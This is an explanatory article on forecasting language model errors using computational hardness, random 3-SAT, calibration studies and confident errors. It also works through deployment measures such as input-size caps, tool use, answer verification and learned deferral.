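Worst-case labels can also make practical problems look harder than they are. Trying every combination of 20 yes-or-no choices takes about a million steps, which is trivial for a computer. For larger problems, Fortnow describes practical tools, including some for mixed-integer programming, a standard method for planning and scheduling. The NP-hardness of nurse rostering in general therefore doesn't show that a particular roster is difficult to work out.

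### Random 3-SAT and its hard region

Average-case analysis measures how hard a typical input is when inputs follow a stated distribution. Random 3-SAT is the standard example, and *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a puzzle about ordering food. Each dish is a variable that is either ordered or not. Each person is a clause with three preferences, such as "likes nachos" or "dislikes pie", and is satisfied if the order meets at least one. The model has to find an order that satisfies everyone or report that none exists.

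The key quantity is the ratio of clauses to variables, $\alpha = m/n$. A random clause rules out one in eight assignments, so the average number of solutions is

$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{m} = \left(2 \cdot \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{\alpha}\right)^{n}.$$

The average number of solutions falls below one when $\alpha$, the ratio of clauses to variables, passes 5.19, so most formulas beyond that point have no solution. The shift from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable formulas comes earlier, at about 4.27, because a few formulas with very many solutions pull up the average. For 75 variables, this shift occurs at about 320 clauses.

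Solving time peaks near that ratio, where solutions are rare or absent and a solver has to search for a long time before it can tell which. Well below the ratio, a solver quickly finds one of many solutions, and well above it, contradictions soon appear. Unlike a complexity class, the ratio is a property of one formula, and anyone can calculate it without solving the formula.

Satisfiability problems in ordinary language have a similar hard region. *Natural Language Satisfiability* (2025) generated random sets of simple sentences and found that the chance of a consistent set was close to 50% only within a narrow band of ratios. Sentences with verbs such as "admires" needed a second ratio, based on the number of different verbs. But these thresholds apply to random problems. A real roster has a lot of structure, and its ratio depends on how someone translates it into clauses.

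### Language models on both sides of the peak

Hazra and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 on roughly 5,000 formulas. When asked to find a solution, all the models except R1 dropped from high accuracy at low and high ratios to about 10% in the hard region. R1, the only one tested as a dedicated reasoning model, was more accurate in the hard region than the others were in the easy regions. Hazra and colleagues argue that inherent hardness explains these declines better than size or depth alone.

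However, the formulas had at most ten variables, so there were at most 1,024 assignments to check, too few to cause the long searches that slow a solver on large formulas. Shortcuts could also produce the dip. Choosing whatever most people want for each dish will often work at low ratios, and "no solution" is nearly always right at high ratios, but neither shortcut is reliable near the critical ratio. This explanation fits the results for the other models, which did better on formulas with more solutions, but R1's accuracy barely depended on the number of solutions.

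*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) later tested 12 models on larger formulas and found no such dip. The formulas were random, with 75 variables, and there were 320 at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. Most models nearly always answered "satisfiable", so their accuracy fell from close to 100% at a ratio of 3.5, where almost all formulas have solutions, to close to zero from 5.0 upwards, where almost none do. GPT-5 and o1 did much better at high ratios.

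An operator who flagged only queries near the critical ratio would have missed many of these errors, because the models did worst on formulas that are easier for a solver. The ratio still predicts the errors because it indicates whether a solution probably exists. A record of the models' bias towards "yes" would have been more useful than a measure of hardness.

To separate reasoning from bias, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of formulas that differ by a single small edit, one with a solution and one without. A model gets credit for a pair only if it gets both formulas right. Always answering "satisfiable" gives 50% accuracy but a paired score of zero, and tossing a coin gives a paired score of 25%. Models not designed for reasoning mostly scored below 20% once there were 25 variables. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables and 35% at 50, though the second figure is uncertain because only about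 a fifth of the runs finished within the time limit.

The type of problem also mattered. On 2-SAT, where each condition has two options and fast algorithms exist, GPT-5 still did well at 50 variables. This is evidence for labelling queries by both type and size, although these formulas were again artificial.

Zhang and colleagues also rewrote the formulas as problems about networks and about packing boxes. Most models gave the same verdict on more than 80% of the rewritten problems. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that everyday wording greatly affects performance, because a model can give consistent verdicts without being accurate, for example by answering "yes" to every problem.

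### Errors on infinitely many inputs

Ziwei Xu and others proved in 2024 that, for some definition of the right answers, any language model makes errors on infinitely many inputs, whatever its architecture or training data. This appears to make labels unnecessary, since every model must hallucinate. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) restates and strengthens the result, then argues that it has no practical importance.

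The proof uses a diagonal argument. Every language model is a computer program, so we can arrange all possible models in a list $h_1, h_2, h_3, \ldots$ and all possible prompts in a list $s_1, s_2, s_3, \ldots$. Now choose the right answer $F(s_i)$ to each prompt so that

$$F(s_i) \notin \{h_1(s_i), h_2(s_i), \ldots, h_i(s_i)\}.$$

Model $h_1$ is wrong on every prompt, $h_2$ is wrong from the second prompt onwards, and $h_{50}$ is wrong from the fiftieth onwards, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

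This choice of right answers is artificial, since there is no reason to think that the right answer to "Is review 212 positive?" is whatever the first few thousand models on a list don't say. Another proof from 2024 uses a more natural question, whether a given computer program will ever stop, which no program can answer correctly in every case. But neither proof gives an operator a reason to expect an error on an ordinary query.

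Suzuki and colleagues reply that infinitely many errors can have a very small total probability. Suppose users send the first prompt half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that is wrong on every prompt after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but it answers only about one query in a million incorrectly. Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, some training method can bring the probability of error as close to zero as desired, whatever the right answers are.

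The method is a lookup table that memorizes all the training examples and returns an empty answer to anything else. To cover every possible prompt of up to 20 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, the table would need more than $10^{28}$ entries. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data can be huge and don't suggest that anyone build such a model. Their result answers the inevitability argument, but it doesn't show that real developers can make errors negligible. They also accept that errors can come from the algorithm, including its computational complexity, so their reply doesn't affect the limits on depth and information flow.

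### Scoring a question's demands

Several groups predict errors on single questions without complexity theory. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, each from 0 to 5 or more. The scales include how much logical reasoning and specialist knowledge a question requires, how unusual it is, and how long it would take a competent person. Another measure records how hard the answer is to guess. Using these ratings, they trained a simple predictor for each of 15 models to estimate whether the model would answer correctly.

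They measured the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows averages across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
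| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Average word vectors | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Only unusualness, time needed and guessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

The ratings lost less accuracy on unfamiliar material than the other full predictors did, which matters to an operator handling queries that no benchmark contains. Results were weaker for o1, the most accurate model tested, which had an AUROC of 0.71 on unseen benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the same research, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The 2025 paper gives GPT-4o an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on unseen benchmarks. AUROC and accuracy are different measures, so the 88% may not be comparable with either figure.

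An AUROC of 0.75 can still be useful. Suppose that 2% of answers are wrong, and that the risk scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The riskiest 5% of queries would then contain about 23% of the errors, a concentration of nearly 5. With an AUROC of 0.84, they would contain about 38%, a concentration of nearly 8. Zhou and colleagues measured their AUROCs on real answers. The counting group in the earlier example had a concentration of 6, but those numbers were invented.

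However, the ratings are a poor substitute for input size. The closest scale, Volume, has one level for work that takes 10 to 100 minutes. If a person needs ten seconds per review, 100 reviews take 17 minutes and 500 take 83, so both get the same rating. Volume also gives the same rating to finding one negative review and counting them all if the two jobs take equally long. Other scales might capture that difference, but none measures how much information has to pass from one part of the input to another.

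Zhou and colleagues didn't give their predictor hardness labels or item counts. Adding both and retesting on unseen benchmarks would show whether complexity theory improves the predictions beyond what the ratings already provide. The benchmarks would need questions of the same type at several sizes, since a size threshold can't improve forecasts on questions that are all short.

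## Are the predicted errors confident ones?

Zhou and colleagues' ratings and the hardness labels estimate how likely a model is to be wrong, but not how sure it will be. The proofs about depth and information flow don't show how sure it will be either. For example, the proof about summaries uses two lists of reviews, one with 247 positive reviews and the other with 253. Because the lists share a summary, the model must get one of them wrong. But it could give "yes" and "no" a probability of 50% each on both lists, and those probabilities would be accurate if the lists were equally common.

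Because the two lists share a summary, the model's confidence must be the same on both, but it need not be high. If the model answers "no" with 95% confidence on the list where "no" is right, it does the same on the list where "no" is wrong. The right level of confidence depends on which lists people send. If 19 out of 20 lists with this summary have a negative majority, a well-calibrated model will answer "no" with 95% confidence, and every mistake it makes on these lists will be a confident error.

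### Theorems that predict doubt

The oldest impossibility result about parity predicts uncertain answers rather than confident errors. Michael Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) that a transformer's predictions on parity become no better than chance as the input grows, measured by the probability given to the right answer. Flipping one bit out of $n$ changes the output by an amount that shrinks like $1/n$, so the model gives nearly the same answer probabilities for two long strings that need opposite answers.

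A two-layer transformer can still compute parity perfectly at any length, using weights that Chiang and Cholak (2022) wrote down in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*. For an odd number of bits, the sign of the model's final score gives the answer, but the score's size is less than $2/n^2$, where $n$ is the number of bits plus one. With 499 bits, the model gives the right answer a probability of at most 0.500002.

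They then showed that the rescaling in layer normalization can make such a model as confident as one likes. An extra layer keeps the sign of the score and replaces its size with a fixed large value. The same layer would make a wrong answer just as confident, since it ignores how small the original score was. (Software for real transformers adds a small constant to the rescaling for numerical stability. With that constant, confidence in Chiang and Cholak's tests still fell as strings got longer, but less than without normalization.)

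A more general result also suggests that the predicted errors should come with low confidence. Russell Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma (1995) concerns yes-or-no functions that every program in some class gets wrong fairly often. For each such function, there is a fairly large set of inputs on which slightly weaker programs can't beat guessing, so their confidence on that set should be 50%. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) relates the lemma to calibration.

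However, a model may not be able to distinguish inputs in the set from other inputs. Suppose a fifth of all queries are in the set, and the model gets half of those right and all the others right. Its overall accuracy is then 90%. If it can't distinguish the two groups, it can report 90% confidence on every query, which matches its accuracy on average, and all its errors will count as confident at a threshold of 0.9.

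*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that some errors must be confident on one task, copying a string of bits. Suppose a model copies strings of zeros of any length and is at least 99% sure of every bit. With most of the position encodings in common use, changing the last zero of a very long string to a one hardly affects the model's output. So the model writes all zeros again, and it is almost as sure of the last bit, now wrong, as it was when copying the original string.

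Training does little to correct this kind of mistake because the training loss is an average over all the bits. If the model gives the correct last bit a probability of 0.001, the mistake adds 6.9 to the total loss but only 0.007 to the average over a 1,000-bit string. In tests on a small transformer and on Google's Gemma 3 4B, the models' outputs for the two strings grew more alike as the strings got longer, and the probability of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted the end of the output too early.

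### Three ways to measure confidence

Researchers mostly use one of these numbers:

- Token probability is the probability that the model gives to its answer, such as the token "yes", before the software picks a token.
- Stated confidence is the percentage that the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.
- Agreement across samples is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer.

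Token probability and agreement across repeated samples can disagree about how confident a model is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that token probability means little after visible reasoning. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the next token is almost certain to be C, whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that agreement reflects randomness in how a model generates text, which is not the same as uncertainty about the world. If the whole answer is a single token, sampling it many times only estimates its token probability.

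Calibration error compares confidence with results. Sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence. If bin $m$ has $n_m$ answers, with average confidence $\text{conf}_m$ and accuracy $\text{acc}_m$, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\big|.$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
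| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 30 | 75% |

Both bins are off by 15 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.15. Overconfidence is average confidence minus overall accuracy, here 81% minus 78%, or 3 points. It is much smaller than the ECE because the two bins are off in opposite directions. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, 12 of the 22 errors are confident.

A model with zero calibration error can still make confident errors. For example, a model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer and gets 95% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but it is just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Its confidence therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 and can't be used to catch errors.

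### Why some models hedge correctly

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why models that have only had pretraining are often well calibrated. Suppose such a model is right 60% of the time on questions where 70% of its samples give the same answer. It could fit its training text better by lowering the probability of that answer on those questions, as in Kalai and colleagues' argument about pretraining. Training should produce this improvement if it is easy to learn. It is easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes anything, even if it can't identify the right one.

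The tests covered models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and used trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the pretrained models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Models trained further to follow instructions were often overconfident. The original Mistral 7B and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences between answers. Preference training doesn't penalize misplaced probability as pretraining does.

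If this account is right, a pretrained model that has to answer a close majority question in one token should give each answer a probability near 50%, at least if the question resembles its training text. Deployed chat models have usually also had post-training, which can make their confidence match their accuracy less well. So post-training, together with grading that rewards guesses, may be the extra cause of confidence, rather than the difficulty of the computation.

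Reasoning can also break calibration, because a model can seldom predict its final answer before working through the steps. But a long computation can leave a model underconfident as well as overconfident. Pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned through school-level word problems. Their most common answer was nearly always right, even though many samples gave a different one.

### Confidence as questions get harder

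In a May 2026 study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Across all question sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers built LifeEval, which gives a person's sex and an age they have reached and asks for the age at which they will die. The model also states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability.

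On the hardest version, with a one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. On the easiest version, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. Models lowered their confidence as the task got harder, but by less than the actual probability fell.

Models vary widely around the average. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty. On their scale, 0 means confidence follows difficulty exactly, and 1 means the model states about the same confidence however hard the question is. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. The five reasoning models averaged 0.168, and the six others averaged 0.732.

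LifeEval is difficult because nobody can know when a particular person will die, and more computation wouldn't help. The model can also see from the question that a one-year margin is narrow. In a majority question, the model can see how long the list is but not how close the vote is, so it has less information for setting its confidence. We therefore can't learn from LifeEval how confidence behaves when the difficulty is computational. The models were also overconfident on logic questions from the American law school admission test, which are closer to a computational task, but those questions differ from the other sets in many ways.

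Michael and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder. If so, overconfidence would appear wherever accuracy is low, whether the cause is missing facts, bad luck or too few layers.

In small models, stated confidence sometimes hardly varies. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found that the median was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every combination of model and test. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose towards that level, not because they hedged more. A single correction wouldn't fix this for all tasks, since the best correction factor for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions designed to mislead. Under the usual formula, which divides the log-odds by this factor,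 a stated 95% stays at about 95% on the science questions and falls to 58% on the misleading ones.

Other evidence suggests that confidence can be informative. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, found that models' high-confidence answers were right more than 90% of the time, and that models were less certain on questions they perceived as harder. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. All of them overestimated their success rate, but most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed.

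### What longer reasoning does to confidence

In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to list every solution to conflict-free course timetabling and subset sum problems. This is one of the few confidence studies whose tasks complexity theorists would recognize. They compared three models that reason briefly (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B with thinking off) with three that reason at length (o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B with thinking on).

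As the problems got more complex, models that reasoned briefly stayed confident while the share of solutions they found dropped sharply. Those that reasoned at length became less confident, and longer reasoning went with lower confidence overall. But only the Qwen comparison uses the same model in both modes, and that model remained badly overconfident. With thinking on, it found 10% of the valid timetables and had a calibration error of 77 points. The researchers measured complexity by the number of solutions a problem has, not by its input size $n$, so the results don't show how confidence changes as $n$ grows.

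*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025) reports a result that looks like the opposite. It tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On questions that a model got wrong at every level, calibration error rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so calibration error is the average confidence in a wrong answer, and o3-mini became noticeably more confident in its mistakes with more reasoning.

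The two findings mostly don't conflict. Guan and colleagues measured models' confidence that their list of solutions was complete, across all problems, and longer reasoning helped the models find more solutions. Mei and colleagues selected questions on which extra reasoning didn't help. On their full set of graduate-level science questions, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered calibration error by 5.5. On obscure factual questions, where reasoning can't supply a missing fact, accuracy barely rose and calibration got worse. Extra reasoning seems to improve calibration when it improves the answers, and otherwise it can make a model more certain.

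Longer reasoning went with less confidence in one study and more in the other. We can't tell from either study what happens when a task needs 40,000 reasoning tokens and the model stops at 30,000. The model might hedge because it hasn't finished, or it might give a total as confidently as if it had.

### Cheap signals of a confident error

An operator could also look for signs of error that don't depend on the task's complexity. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested several such signs on the on-device model that Apple makes available to developers, which has about three billion weights. The model stated about 99% confidence almost regardless of whether it was right. The table gives AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones.

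| Signal | Trivia questions | Arithmetic word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Response length | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement across five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Response length was useless for predicting errors on trivia and only a weak signal on arithmetic (0.680). Pandey and colleagues suggest that length is a sign of difficulty only when the model works through steps, which fits the token-budget view. A classifier that used 15 visible features of short, confident answers, such as length, readability and hedging words, reached only 0.548. Sampling worked much better, but it requires five answers instead of one. These results come from one small model, and larger models' answers may contain more visible signs of error.

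Agreement among a model's answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked questions about terms that a document defines in an unusual way, without showing the model the definition. One contract, for example, uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names in an exhibit. A model that sees only a clause about reporting misuse of the Trademarks will naturally assume that the word has its ordinary meaning. The lease in the earlier example poses the same problem, since clause 22 doesn't explain what counts as a Core Obligation.

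On invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 such questions wrong. In 93 of those (41%), it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. On a subset of 456 questions, disagreement between samples, the entropy of the votes (how evenly they were spread over the options) and stated confidence each had an AUROC of about 0.62. For common words given a new meaning, the figures fell to 0.557, 0.557 and 0.463, the last slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance.

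Adding the definition to the prompt makes these questions much easier and can make confidence informative. Jev, a model that reports its own confidence, had an AUROC of 0.643 without a definition and 0.815 with one. The definition also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so better calibration may not be the only reason for the increase. Either way, these confident errors come from missing information, and a hardness label based on the visible text wouldn't predict them.

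A model's own judgment of difficulty isn't a reliable warning either. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models 60 graduate microeconomics problems, with and without a red herring (a passage that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer). The red herring cut accuracy by about 12 points on average. In a separate test, the models rated the difficulty of each problem without solving it. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points, from 66.6% to 49.0%, on the quarter of problems they rated easiest, and by 6.1 points, from 38.1% to 32.0%, on the quarter they rated hardest.

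Part of this difference arises because a model that never solves the original problem can't do worse with a red herring. Models never solved the original in 42% of the cases rated hardest, but only 14% of those rated easiest. When Akimitsu left out those cases, the trend weakened and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero. A difficulty rating is also not the same as confidence in a particular answer. Still, the red herring leaves the required computation and the right answer unchanged, and the models didn't rate the problems as harder with it, but if anything as slightly easier. The red herring also made models without a reasoning mode more likely to repeat the same answer across attempts, even as their accuracy fell, so checking for agreement would have missed some of these errors.

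### Testing hardness and confidence together

A search of work up to November 2026 found no study that compares models' confidence on tasks labelled hard and easy. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories using accuracy alone. Veličković and colleagues came closest by tracking confidence and accuracy together as a model learned parity, but they didn't compare parity with a matched easy task.

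Altabaa and colleagues' link-checking and reachability tasks would be a good basis for such a study, because at least one pretrained model passed link-checking without reasoning and none passed reachability. Both questions can use the same list of links. Half the answers to each question should be "yes", and the size should rise from 8 to 128.

The researchers should record confidence before they grade any answers. They could collect the token probability of the answer, the agreement across ten samples, and the model's stated confidence before and after the attempt. *Blind Spots* (2026), which studied command-line tasks, shows how to measure stated confidence before the attempt. It gave the model only the instructions, asked five times for its chance of success, and averaged the replies. Reasoning has to be off at that stage, because the model could otherwise solve the problem before it states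 its confidence. The researchers should then run the questions again with reasoning on.

Models tend to be overconfident whenever their accuracy is low, so the study needs a second comparison as well as the matched easy task. This should use questions that are difficult for another reason, such as yes-or-no trivia, chosen so that the model gets the same share right. If it is right 60% of the time on both reachability and trivia, and equally confident on both, then computational hardness adds nothing to its overconfidence. Testing a pretrained model alongside its chat version would show how much post-training contributes to the overconfidence.

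If the study includes majority questions, the researchers should vary the size of the majority at each list length to see whether confidence depends on it or only on the length. They should also check for a bias towards one answer. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma 4 12B was right 50.9% of the time when it compared sizes, and a tendency to give one response explained its behaviour better than graded uncertainty did.

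With 500 questions per task and size, the extreme outcomes would be easy to tell apart. A model that guesses on reachability and always reports at least 90% confidence would make about 250 confident errors, and one that always reports 50% would make none. A confident-error rate of 10% would have a margin of error of less than three percentage points. The most useful comparison would be between answers with the same reported confidence. If errors are more common on hard-labelled tasks among those answers, the label helps predict errors that the model's confidence doesn't reveal. If confidence instead falls to 50% along with accuracy, an operator could find these errors from the reported confidence, without complexity theory.

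## What such forecasts could change in deployment and monitoring

An operator who can label a query as hard before the model answers could refuse it above a certain size, require the model to reason at length, hand the calculation to ordinary code, send the query to a person, or let the model answer and check more of these answers afterwards. No operator is known to have restricted a model's use on complexity grounds, though some may have unpublished rules. Schnabel and colleagues recommend reasoning and tool calls to practitioners who suspect that a task is BAPO-hard, but they didn't test this advice in a deployed system.

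### Limits on input size and reasoning

Researchers who blame the architecture would support a cap on input size. The cap should depend on the question, because most models in Schnabel and colleagues' tests stayed accurate on easy tasks at input sizes where they were guessing on hard ones. The hotel chain might allow 500 reviews for "Which review mentions a broken lift?" and only 50 for "Are most of these positive?" The chain would also have to choose a theory, because majority questions count as easy under TC0, which gives no reason to cap them.

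The chain has to measure the number 50 because no theory predicts it. Suppose the chain wants an error rate below 5% at the cap. A model that is wrong 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting 59 questions in a row right ($0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$), so a run of 59 right answers would be reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 5%. The test questions should include close votes about as often as real queries do.

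A cap also blocks lopsided votes that the model would have judged correctly, and users may get around it in ways that produce wrong answers. Suppose someone splits 500 reviews into ten batches of 50 and asks whether most reviews in each batch are positive. Six batches could have 26 positive reviews each and the other four only 10 each. That gives six "yes" answers out of ten, although only 196 of the 500 reviews are positive. Asking for a count from each batch and adding the counts with code would avoid this.

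Researchers who treat reasoning tokens as a budget would rather raise the budget than refuse the query. The tokens needed for majority and reachability grow with the input, so *Reasoning about Reasoning* warns that any fixed budget eventually becomes too small. It would be better to set the budget per review. But every reasoning token can attend to the whole input, so if the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input, the computation eventually grows at least with the square of the input's length. Ten times as many reviews then take about 100 times as much computation.

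The delay from reasoning varies a lot between models. In *HARISSA*, Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed small models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A Qwen model with four billion weights took 9.8 seconds to answer directly and 81 seconds with reasoning. For a small Gemma model, reasoning took only about 1.5 times as long as a direct answer.

A minimum token budget fails when the model doesn't use the tokens for the right steps. GPT-5.2, for example, did not count even when instructed to. Specifying the procedure worked better on reachability problems, where GPT-5.2 stayed accurate with its internal reasoning off if it was prompted to write out a graph search.

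### Sending the calculation to code

All three camps have reasons to support using code. A program can run for as many steps as the task needs, and it adds up an unusual list as reliably as a common one.

*How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) tested 15 models on structured data returned by other software and found that writing code often beat answering directly on questions that required filtering or aggregating records. Even with code and a description of the data's structure, gpt-oss-120b got only about two thirds of the filtering questions right, compared with 97% of the aggregation questions.

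*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) tested four reasoning models on predicting what 427 short programs would do, a task that often involves tracking variables. The models were right 85% to 98% of the time. Giving them tools corrected 58% of the errors that came from faulty computation, one of the study's nine error types.

Code can also return a wrong answer when the model sets up the problem incorrectly. In the lease, a search program would reliably follow any list of cross-references, but a model first has to extract that list from legal prose, and one missing reference can change the result. With hotel reviews, code can count the verdicts, but a model has to decide whether each review is positive. Tool access can also introduce new mistakes. *From Proof to Program* (2025) examines reasoning errors that appear when models solve mathematical problems with a code interpreter.

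None of these measurements covers reachability in long documents, where the hardness theories most consistently predict failure in a single pass.

### What it takes to check an answer

Sending queries to people, or auditing answers afterwards, works only if someone can tell whether an answer is right. How much work this takes depends on the task and often on the answer itself.

If the model answers that the landlord can end the lease, it can cite the chain from clause 9 through Schedule 2 and clause 22 to clause 31, and a lawyer can check those four passages. If it answers that the landlord can't, it has no such chain to cite. At best, it can list everything that clause 9 leads to, and the lawyer has to confirm that no reference leads out of that list. In the worst case, this means going through all 300 cross-references.

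| Answer | Evidence the model can give | Work needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a route" | The route | One lookup per link |
| "There is no route" | Every point reachable from the start | Up to every link in the network |
| "243 of the 500 reviews are positive" | A verdict on each review | All 500 verdicts |
| "This roster meets the rules" | The roster | One pass through the rules |
| "No roster is cheaper" | Often nothing short | Possibly as much as finding the roster |

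Checking a count by sampling can save work, but only when the result isn't close. If 400 of 500 reviews are positive, a random sample of 20 will almost always have a positive majority. If 243 are positive, the share is 48.6%, which is 1.4 points below half. For a margin of error of 1.4 points, a sample would have to include about 450 of the 500 reviews.

An operator could therefore require models to give evidence for their answers wherever short evidence exists, and have software check it. Most models in Zhang and colleagues' tests called nearly every formula satisfiable. Requiring a solution with each such answer would expose many of those errors, because a program can test a proposed solution almost instantly. People could then focus on checking counts, negative answers and claims that something is the best possible.

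### An illustrative day of 100,000 queries

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model answers 100,000 queries a day and 4% of them belong to a hard class.

| | Queries | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard class | 4,000 | 30% | 1,200 |
| All other queries | 96,000 | 2% | 1,920 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3.12% | 3,120 |

The hard class has 38% of the errors and 4% of the queries, so its concentration is about 9.6.

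A real labeller would miss some hard queries because the task in a message is difficult to identify. Suppose it finds 60% of the hard queries and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then diverts 2,400 + 960 = 3,360 queries, which would have produced 720 + 19 = 739 errors, or about 24% of all errors. If a person spends five minutes on each diverted query, the work takes 280 hours, or an eight-hour day for 35 people.

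Reasoning changes this calculation considerably. Suppose it cuts the error rate in the hard class from 30% to 4% and leaves the other queries unaffected:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 3,120 | 2,080 |
| Concentration of the hard class | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| Errors among the 3,360 diverted queries | 739 | 115 |
| Share of all errors | 24% | 5.5% |
| Diverted queries per error caught | 4.5 | 29 |

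The label could still be useful for deciding when the model should reason. If the operator turned on reasoning only for the 3,360 flagged queries, it would prevent 624 errors without human review. Sending those queries to people instead would prevent at most 739 errors, and only if the people made no mistakes.

The label helps auditors find errors with little extra work. If the operator can check 500 answers a day, a random sample would contain about 16 errors, and a sample of flagged answers about 110. But checking only flagged answers would give no information about the other 96,640 queries, which contain most of the errors. Checking 250 answers from each group would find about 61 errors, and weighting each group's error rate by the group's size would still give an estimate of the overall rate. Researchers who attribute most errors to training have particular reason to include unflagged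 answers, because they expect many failures on queries that count as easy under every theory.

These figures count all errors, but an operator may mainly want to catch the confident ones. Suppose 40% of the errors outside the hard class are confident. The concentration of confident errors in the hard class is then 13.9 if 80% of the hard-class errors are confident, and 6.0 if only 20% are. No study has measured whether the true share is closer to 80% or 20%.

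### Deferral by a learned signal

An operator could instead defer queries when the model's own confidence is low. Stated confidence is often too weak a signal for this, so Alkiek and colleagues trained a stronger one in HARISSA, published in September 2026. It uses two probes, which are simple classifiers applied to the model's internal vectors. The first estimates whether the model will answer correctly, using the vector at the last token of the prompt. The second estimates whether a finished answer is correct, using the vector at the answer's last token. Alkiek and colleagues also fine-tuned the model so that these vectors would carry more information about correctness.

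HARISSA tries the cheapest way of answering first. On a single device, this is a direct answer, followed by reasoning if needed. On a server, it can choose among Qwen models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. It skips an option if the first probe's estimate is too low and stops at the first answer that the second probe rates highly enough. If the last option's answer also gets a low rating, HARISSA sends the query to a person. The cost it tries to reduce is

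$$\mathcal{R} = P(\text{wrong answer delivered}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\text{seconds}] + \mu\,P(\text{deferral}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of a second's delay and $\mu$ the cost of a deferral, both measured in wrong answers. If $\mu$ is 0.1, ten deferrals cost as much as one wrong answer, so a deferral is worthwhile only when the answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. By that standard, diverting the flagged queries in the illustrative day makes sense without reasoning, when 22% of them go wrong. It doesn't with reasoning, when only 3.4% do.

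The tests used multiple-choice questions from MedQA, from a second set of medical exams called MedMCQA, and from BBH, a collection of reasoning puzzles.

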